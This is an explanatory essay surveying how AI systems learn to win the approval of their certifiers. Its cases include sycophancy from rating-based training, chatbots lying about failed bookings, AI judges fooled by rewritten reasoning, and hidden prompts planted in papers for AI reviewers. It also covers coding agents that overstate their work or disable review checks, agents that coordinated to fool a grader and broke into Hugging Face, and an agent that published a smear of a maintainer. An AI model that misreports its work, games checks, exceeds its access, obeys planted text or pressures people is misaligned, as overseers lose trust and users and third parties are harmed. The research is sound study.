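Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it with probability $p$ and corrects it otherwise. Training makes an answer with reward $r$ more likely by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones. The probability of agreeing then changes by

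$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

So sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. For example, if the model initially agrees 40% of the time, agreeing answers all score 1, correcting answers all score 0 and $\beta$ is 1, then training raises agreement to 64%. The same reward makes a model much less sycophantic if it is confident of the facts. If it already corrects the user 99% of the time, agreement rises only from 1% to 2.7%.

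The reward comes from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that training on this reward doesn't always increase agreement, even when raters usually prefer the agreeing answer. In the usual type of reward model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one over the other. Suppose there is one correcting answer and ten agreeing ones, all equally likely before training. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they prefer the correction 99% of the time. The agreeing answers then score about 0.09 below the correction on average, so very gentle training would reduce agreement. Harder training nearly eliminates the terrible answer and leaves the nine that beat the correction. At a training strength of $\beta = 1$, agreement rises from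 about 91% to 93%.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion to each, and had a model write 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

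RLHF therefore doesn't push towards flattery everywhere, since the reward favoured the correction on most of these questions. But a model that tells a third of misinformed users they are right would still do real damage. The answers were somewhat artificial because the researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree, so the rate in real conversations could differ.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Some may find it kinder to the user, and others may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the preference for agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. They present this as a conjecture and haven't tested it. In most consumer products, users do rate replies to their own messages, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

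### Training on users' own ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this kind of rating in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama 3, which its developers had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Micah Carroll also took part in the re-examination of Wen's experiment.

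In one setting, a user asks an assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to give the assistant poor ratings when it mentioned the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking if they were sure about New York in this weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

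The most worrying result came from varying the share of "gameable" users in the therapy setting. These users approved of harmful encouragement, while the rest approved of sensible advice. Each user had a short description that made gameable users sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others sound able to make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It still told the two groups apart when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

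This would be very hard to see in overall ratings. If 2% of users switch from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, the approval rate rises by 2 points, and most product teams would count that as a small success. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal it either, because the model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing conventional safety examples into the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them. This is probably harder to catch, because users who are lied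 to eventually find out that they have no ticket, but those who are steered away may never realise that the assistant had a reason to discourage them.

When the researchers let the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The training had never rewarded this reasoning directly. Anyone checking it for signs that the model meant to exploit people would have found mostly kind intentions, but such written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers.

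The experiment's obvious weakness is that none of the users were real. The researchers decided which users would reward harmful encouragement, so the experiment shows how a model behaves when such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes their frequency less important, since almost any large user base will include a few. They also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' ratings has produced misleading behaviour in real products, and question only how far the same is true of training on paid raters.

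### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Some evidence came from real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on the 24th and 25th. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

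In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also had examples in which the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse.

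OpenAI's account is informed, but the company called it an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the ratings. The direction of the change does match the predictions of Shapira and of Williams.

Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's other standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

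Users' approval helped to train the model and then helped to certify it as ready. A model that has learned to win people's approval will do well in a test of whether people approve of it, so the user tests added little protection against the fault that training on approval had introduced. The expert testers were more useful because the model hadn't been trained to win their approval. OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and that it would in future block a release over concerns about behaviour even if the user tests looked good.

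### A Llama 4 version tuned for voters

In the same month, Meta ran into trouble with a different set of human judges, the visitors who vote on Chatbot Arena. It released its Llama 4 models and advertised that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the site. *Llama 4*, by the software developer and blogger Willison, reproduced the announcement. The score works like a chess rating, with models gaining or losing points as visitors vote on pairs of answers. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a report in a machine-learning newsletter, the experimental version took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

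The Llama 4 model that Meta entered in the Arena was not the one people could download. After users raised questions, LMArena, which runs the Arena, published more than 2,000 of the votes and a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was changing its rules. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the rankings, where it stood 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

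The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates how much the tuning achieved, because the score differences between models on the list were often marginal. The Decoder noted that even some older systems ranked above widely used models from Anthropic. The ranks still show that a company could gain a lot of publicity by submitting one model to the voters and releasing another.

Meta told reporters that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't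 tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Tuning a model for voters isn't necessarily a trick, since an answer that people prefer is often a better answer. It becomes one to the extent that voters reward things other than quality, and the published rankings can't separate quality from those other things. Substituting one model for another is easier to judge. The voters honestly judged the answers they saw, but anyone who thought the score applied to the downloadable Maverick was misled. In the hospital example, it would be as if the director had tested and approved one version of the payroll software and the firm had then installed another.

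## What happens when the certifier is itself an AI model?

Chatbot Arena's voters read two answers and pick one. Nobody can certify a long-running AI agent that way, because one run can leave a transcript of millions of tokens and training needs verdicts on thousands of runs. Failures can also be hard to spot. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that when an agent uses a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, the only sign of a failure may be something that appeared briefly in one screenshot in the middle of a long run.

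A short program can check some tasks, for instance by looking for the file that the agent was supposed to save. But somebody has to write that program for each task, and *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a study of agents that use a graphical interface, rejected this as infeasible for its varied tasks. And no simple program could tell whether the payroll firm's email describes the software accurately. Developers therefore often use an AI judge.

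An AI judge used in training is usually a fixed program, and the model being trained can send it as many attempts as the developer will pay for. A person who kept receiving the same odd message would grow suspicious, but a fixed judge evaluates each attempt as if it were the first. If one kind of wrong answer gets past the judge, that kind will probably keep getting past it, and each success makes the model more likely to produce it again. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI agents, reports that when its AI judge was used as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge and got wrong results accepted. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

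### A model that marks its own arithmetic

Some developers have a model judge its own answers, since that needs no human labels. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of this on a small model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, using school arithmetic problems. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, then judged each answer right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Zhou trained it towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected, then repeated the cycle, a method called self-play. Zhou compared the model's verdicts with the answer key on 1,319 problems outside the training set.

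During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right went from 21% to 20%. The judge's verdicts caused this inflation. When Zhou instead rewarded the model according to the answer key and kept the rest of the training the same, the gap between verdicts and truth didn't widen, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

The accuracy was so low because Zhou told the model to answer in a terse format with its reasoning mode switched off, which left plenty of wrong answers for training to polish. Write $a$ for the share of answers that are right, $f$ for the judge's false positive rate and $m$ for the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

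$$(1-a)f - a\,m,$$

which can't be more than $1-a$. A model that is right 20% of the time can look up to 80 points better than it is, and one that is right 84% of the time at most 16 points better. When Zhou let the model reason step by step on a related set of problems, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was 9 points. Self-judging therefore does most damage on tasks that the model can't yet do, which are also the tasks where developers most need a training signal.

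The judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. Zhou attributes this to the judge scoring how plausible a finished answer seems when it has no answer key. The best evidence comes from changing the judge's procedure. When told to redo the calculation and reject anything doubtful, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the other answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it works alone, so it could have caught nearly all the errors under the first procedure too.

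Some of the improvement may come from giving the solver more room to reason. In a repeat with Google's Gemma model, Zhou allowed the ordinary judge 256 tokens and the independent solver 2,048, with reasoning switched on. The inflation appeared in three of that repeat's five training runs, so it isn't inevitable.

Asking other judges didn't help much. A Qwen judge three and a half times the size of the original accepted 77% of the trained model's wrong answers, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%. Even a panel of three judges from different families, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55%. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share. On arithmetic, though, shared errors explain only a small part of it, because each judge was very lax on its own. The panel accepted 581 wrong answers, and it would still have accepted about 497 if the judges had erred independently.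 Overlap mattered more on programming problems, where the judges unanimously accepted wrong programs 2.4 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Training the model against the panel raised the panel's false positive rate from 41% to 73%, and also made it easier to fool a larger judge that had played no part in the training.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can do the task. On the programming problems, this helped the larger judges but hurt the smallest, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires answers that a program can compare exactly, which rules out tasks like writing a sales email. For open-ended work, the nearest equivalent is to write the criteria before looking at the agent's output. Rosset and colleagues do this because they found that a model asked to write and apply criteria in a single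 step tailored them to whatever the agent had done.

### The same clicks with a different commentary

Zhou's training changed the answers themselves, whereas *Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed only what the agent wrote about its work. The researchers took 800 recorded runs of agents doing tasks on the web, such as shopping and booking rooms. Each record included the screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning at every step. Another model rewrote only the reasoning. Nine AI models served as judges, and only the rewriting could account for a systematic change in their verdicts.

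Some rewrites of the agent's reasoning changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. Others falsely claimed progress, invented faults in the website, or reinterpreted the task to fit what the agent had done. In one run, the agent was asked to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on 30 March, but it clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly failed it. When the reasoning was rewritten to say that the agent had picked 30 March, Gemini passed it, even though the record still showed the click on 31 March.

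Invented progress had the largest effect, raising GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27 points, from about 29% to 56%. Changes of style alone typically added 5 to 10 points. Reasoning that blamed the website raised the rate even for the more robust judges, by 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for o4-mini, which more than doubled o4-mini's rate. Errors in reading the screenshots don't explain much of this, because GPT-4o's rate still rose by 17.5 points when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions.

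Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut GPT-4o's 27-point increase to 18 and the smaller increases for Claude and o4-mini to about 3. But the judges then failed more runs that had succeeded. Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning altogether, reduced the share of successful runs they recognised by 10 to 20 points. The judges had mostly become stricter without getting better at telling success from failure, much like the judge in the prosecutor example who raises the standard for conviction when no better investigation is available.

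These results show how easily the judges are misled, but give little evidence of how often agents write this way unprompted. In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers ran two agents on 50 tasks and told one to sound confident and play down its problems. Both succeeded about equally often, but two AI judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 supplied some of the reference labels, which the researchers checked against human judgements.

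### What an evaluator's errors do in training

A judge can also be wrong without any manipulation, and the agent is then trained on its mistakes. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, studied a small AI evaluator that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. Their published figures for Linux imply that it passed about 25% of failed runs and rejected about 52% of successful ones. They regard the false passes as more harmful because they reward the agent for failing, whereas a missed success mainly slows learning.

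Their remedy is to measure both error rates on a separate set of tasks and adjust the reward. If $\tilde r$ is the evaluator's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the agent receives

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{1 - f - m},$$

with $f$ and $m$ as before. With the Linux figures, a pass earns about 3.3 and a fail about −1.1. Failed runs then earn 0 on average and successful ones earn 1, as they would with a perfect evaluator.

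| Success rate on desktop tasks | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Trained on the evaluator's verdicts as given | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Trained on the adjusted reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The agent learned something even from a poor evaluator, and correcting for the evaluator's errors helped further, though only slightly on Linux. But the correction assumes that errors fall on failed runs at random. It only shifts and rescales the rewards, so a failed run still earns 3.3 if the evaluator passes it and −1.1 if not. An agent that found a reliable way to make unfinished work look finished would keep using it. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the error rates may change as the agent changes.

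Giving the judge better evidence helps more directly. In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a newer AI judge that saw only what the researchers supplied accepted 15% of failed runs on Android phones and 28% on Linux desktops. A verifier that could open files and query databases on the machine accepted 8% and 14%. It treated the agent's report of success as a claim to check, and gave no verdict in about a fifth of the cases.

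### Hidden messages to AI reviewers

People exploit AI judges too. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* reported that 17 research papers on a public preprint site contained hidden text asking AI tools for a good review. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers. Most of the messages asked only for praise or acceptance, but three specified which strengths the review should stress and which trivial faults it could mention. Authors may have removed other messages before making their papers public, so nobody knows the true number.

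A message hidden in a paper works only if the reviewer has passed the job to an AI model. Some authors defended their messages as traps for reviewers who did this. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a neutral instruction would have worked equally well as a trap, and these messages all favoured the author.

Conferences treated the messages as misconduct. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to write reviews with AI. ICML's *Publication Ethics* held that this didn't excuse the messages, just as bribing a reviewer is wrong even though reviewers mustn't take bribes. ICML found a handful of cases among papers it had already accepted, but let the acceptances stand because the conference was about a week away. For 2026, ICLR classed the practice as attempted collusion and also held the reviewer responsible if the message worked. Under ICML's *Peer-review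 Ethics*, one such message is grounds for rejecting everything its authors have submitted, even if some of them didn't know about it.

ICML then used the technique itself. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each submitted paper telling any AI model to include two phrases, picked at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. They found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those people. The method worked because AI models still obeyed text hidden in the document under review. In tests shortly before the deadline, most models did so more than 80% of the time.

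NeurIPS, another large conference, copied the method in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes the objections that followed. One reviewer, Sören Auer, found the hidden text and at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had put it there.

Even when hidden text is banned, authors can tailor their visible text to an AI reviewer. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that ordinary, visible changes in presentation could systematically sway AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Such rewriting would be hard to forbid, since journals encourage authors to write clearly.

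### How AI judges compare with human ones

Both human and AI judges can be persuaded to accept wrong answers. Wen's human evaluators and Zhou's AI judge both accepted more wrong answers after training, though the tasks differ too much to rank the two. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that AI models gave way more often to objections that came with fuller reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct, as people often do. Human judges can also be threatened, whereas an AI judge has no career or inbox to target. After someone published the names of reviewers for ICLR's 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) received reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion that left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. It reset every score to an earlier state.

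AI judges are also more uniform, which makes them easier to audit and easier to exploit. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites evidence that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, so a trick that works on one is more likely to work on another. A judge whose scores are fairly accurate overall can also be poor at choosing between individual answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores tracked the reference scores moderately well overall, but choosing the answer it scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. It gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of the comparisons. In a separate test on pairs of answers, asking it directly which was better raised the figure from 21%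 to 61%.

AI models are often used as certifiers because having people do all the checking would take too much labour. ICLR needed 18,054 reviewers to write 76,139 reviews, and its organisers concluded that people alone couldn't check that many for signs of careless AI use. They ran two automatic detectors and passed the flagged reviews to the people in charge of each paper. But making an AI judge harder to fool can take more computation, which reduces its advantage. In *Gaming the Judge*, polling GPT-4o 32 times instead of 4 and taking the majority verdict reduced the effect of confident wording by about a third, at eight times the computation.

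A repair to a certifying program applies to every later verdict, as the style check added in *Gaia2* did, but it can take skilled work. Rosset and colleagues spent three weeks and 32 experiments on a verifier with a false positive rate between 1% and 8%. Two older verifiers, running on older models, accepted at least 22% and 45% of failed attempts. The new verifier agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. An automated research agent starting from scratch needed about a day to reach 70% of that quality. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists keeping a judge reliable while a model trains against it as an unsolved problem.

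People are harder to correct than AI models, but they sometimes correct their own mistakes. Auer withdrew his objection after he found the same kind of hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online. A fixed AI judge that reviews each paper separately cannot detect that a trick has been repeated.

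## Do AI agents do this in tests and in real work?

AI agents certainly cheat in tests, but it is harder to establish how often they do so by manipulating a certifier, because most published rates combine several kinds of shortcut.

### What published cheating rates count

CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, estimates how likely each major model is to take a shortcut towards its objective. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest estimate, 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek reached 75%, and Grok 78%.

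The shortcuts include finding a hidden answer key and copying a competitor's work. An agent that finds the answer key hasn't influenced anybody's judgement, at least until it presents the answer as its own. But the Center's researchers first noticed the problem in a test built from freelance jobs, where an agent might fake a 3D rendering with an image generator, which would deceive the client who has to approve the job. A single probability can't distinguish these cases, and it isn't an estimate for ordinary work, where tempting shortcuts may be rarer or more common than in the benchmark.

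Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the tendency effectively. This suggests that part of the score reflects how a model behaves when nobody has told it the rule, a criticism also made of the Palisade chess study.

The UK government's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating only if it falls outside a task's scope or the rules explicitly ban it. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of their runs, and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. Each model had 475 runs, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. When the institute asked the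 models about their runs afterwards, most did not admit what they had done. For certification, the denials matter more than the cheating, because someone who asks a model how it got a result is deciding whether to accept it.

These figures may soon be out of date. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

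A model may not have one general tendency to manipulate. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in settings such as bargaining, debating and selling. In five settings, they ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when its instructions permitted it. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average across the ten pairs of settings was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling. Rankings of only six models are noisy, so a weak common tendency could still exist, but a single leaderboard would be a poor guide to which model to trust with the hospital contract.

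Their sales setting is close to the payroll firm's. The model had a product's true specification, including its defects, and answered five factual questions from a scripted buyer. A program checked each answer against the specification. Product quality, which determined whether honest answers would lose the sale, had more than three times as much effect on misleading and false answers as either the instructions or the incentives. This fits the calculation for the two hospitals. All six models complied when their instructions prohibited manipulation. But a scripted buyer can't be persuaded, so the experiment doesn't show whether a customer would have believed the models' answers.

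### Coding agents that report more than they did

A developer who gives a coding agent a task and returns an hour later usually reads the agent's own report first. The developer is the certifier, and their acceptance of the work is the certificate.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents' reports on their own work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They randomly selected 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each where they could, 435 in all. One researcher compared each report with the record of what the agent had done before writing it, and another verified the result. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported, and 57 of those reports contained three or more such claims.

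To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues categorized a separate set of 339 claims that an agent had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fall into more than one category.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
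| Misreporting an observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Giving a faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent claimed that a tool prints no closing message in a trial run, although the user had shown it one that did |
| Crediting evidence to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" while the healthy system was still running the old version |

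Overstatement probably leads this list partly because Yang and colleagues found the claims through users' challenges, and users have little reason to challenge a report that understates the work.

Many of the false claims accompanied real work. The agent that reported "Done" had combined the changes correctly and passed 225 tests, so a developer who glanced at the test results would have seen nothing wrong. But those tests supported a different claim from the one the agent made. Clearing up a challenged claim took a median of three more messages from the user, and users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions.

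It is unclear how many of these reports amount to manipulation. An agent that miscounts a list has made a mistake, and Yang and colleagues didn't try to establish what any agent intended. If manipulation only requires carelessness about whether a claim is true, as Klenk argues, many of the overstatements would qualify. Training could also encourage overstatement. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to predict how software would respond and learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

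An agent's own records often contained evidence that its claim was false. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the record of the work and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. With a procedure built around their categories, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

A stricter definition gives a much lower rate. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research lab Transluce examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own work. It counted an agent as *overselling* if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or better verified than the evidence supported, and the agent could easily have given an accurate account. A case was severe if the behaviour was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions,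 and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

The 1.8% and 37% figures are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, however minor. The two studies also share a source, so they don't independently confirm each other.

In one of the severe cases, the agent had to interview the user about a planned product and record the decisions for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. In its reasoning, the agent treated each blank as a specific choice, and it then saved a list of decisions. The user asked where the answers had come from. This resembles the forged entry in the sales database, because the agent itself supplied verdicts that only the user could give.

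### Agents that remove the reviewer

Coding projects often have certifiers besides the user, such as a colleague who must approve each change or an automatic test that blocks faulty code. Transluce also counted how often agents weakened these checks without permission and found severe cases in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions.

One agent had prepared a change to a project that required a reviewer's approval and a passing test before anything could be merged into its main version. The agent told the user that the tests had passed and that it was merging the change. It then switched off both requirements, merged the change, and switched them back on. The project's software deployed the change automatically. No reviewer had assessed the change, so the agent had no reviewer to deceive. Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, or invented a human approval.

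In their written reasoning, agents mostly gave mundane reasons for skipping checks. They often called it "pragmatic" or "expedient", especially when they considered the change small. Some had been explicitly told to follow the review process but decided that it was out of proportion to the task. Human programmers make the same argument, sometimes correctly, but reviews are required so that the person who wrote the code doesn't decide whether it needs one.

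The 1.9% is difficult to interpret. Many sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions that did have one must be higher. But almost half of the severe cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules. Some users also seemed to go along with the evasion, for example by asking for further changes after an agent had repeatedly overridden the project's protections. Transluce may also have missed some cases, because it found it hard to detect agents that misled by leaving something out. Each model had worked on different tasks, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

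### Days of work to fool a check that nobody ran

The largest known attempt to mislead a grader happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on the ExploitGym benchmark. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a flag as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, which was unintended. The agents were told that any other method would fail.

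Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) about agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and about 1,200, many with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Nearly all the agents were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

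Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have stopped there, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that an AI model would also read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way.

Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to make a calculated flag look legitimate. Some tried to substitute easier targets, some tried to alter the records of what they had done, and some tried to interfere with the grading. One agent coordinated much of this by handing out assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might produce useful information for the rest, which an agent interested only in its own score wouldn't do.

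The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the grader worked. According to METR, learning this seems to have mattered more to them than finding the answers, and many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. About 700 agents took part, although they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. By 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, they still had no general way to fool the grader.

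The agents were therefore trying to manipulate a certifier that they only expected to exist. Expecting a check discouraged them from simply submitting the calculated flag, but it didn't make them honest. Their task was impossible, so they had no honest way to pass, and a stricter grader can't fix that. This makes the case more extreme than that of the difficult hospital.

The incident doesn't provide a cheating rate, because the 1,200 agents influenced one another and so aren't independent observations. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. The incident doesn't show what an agent working alone on the same task would have done.

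The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, though METR says that any important removals are noted in the report. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators couldn't run the internal model themselves. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

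The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. The descriptions of what individual agents were thinking are therefore less certain than the finding about the missing check, which concerns how OpenAI had configured its own test.

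### A public attack on a volunteer

Human certifiers can also face pressure from an agent, but the public evidence for this is mainly one case from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and helps decide which code changes it accepts. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the program faster. Shambaugh rejected it because Matplotlib requires a human who understands each new piece of code, and because the maintainers had set this task aside to help beginners learn.

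The agent then published a blog post about him. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent researched his past contributions to make him look like a hypocrite, presented invented details as fact, and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. He says the agent was trying to bully its way into the software by damaging his reputation. Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that the agent answered the refusal with a link to the post. The agent later apologised, and Shambaugh didn't accept the code.

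He later wrote that the code would not have been merged anyway. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the particular computer. If the pressure had worked, the agent would have gained approval for a change that Matplotlib's maintainers didn't think worth making.

It is less certain that the agent acted on its own. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports an anonymous account from the person who ran it. The operator claimed not to have requested the post or read it before publication, and called the project a social experiment. The agent's personality file contained instructions in ordinary English to have strong opinions and not let people intimidate it. Shambaugh finds the operator's account believable, but an anonymous operator has an obvious reason to blame the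 agent. It is also possible that the agent wrote the post as retaliation, without expecting Shambaugh to change his mind.

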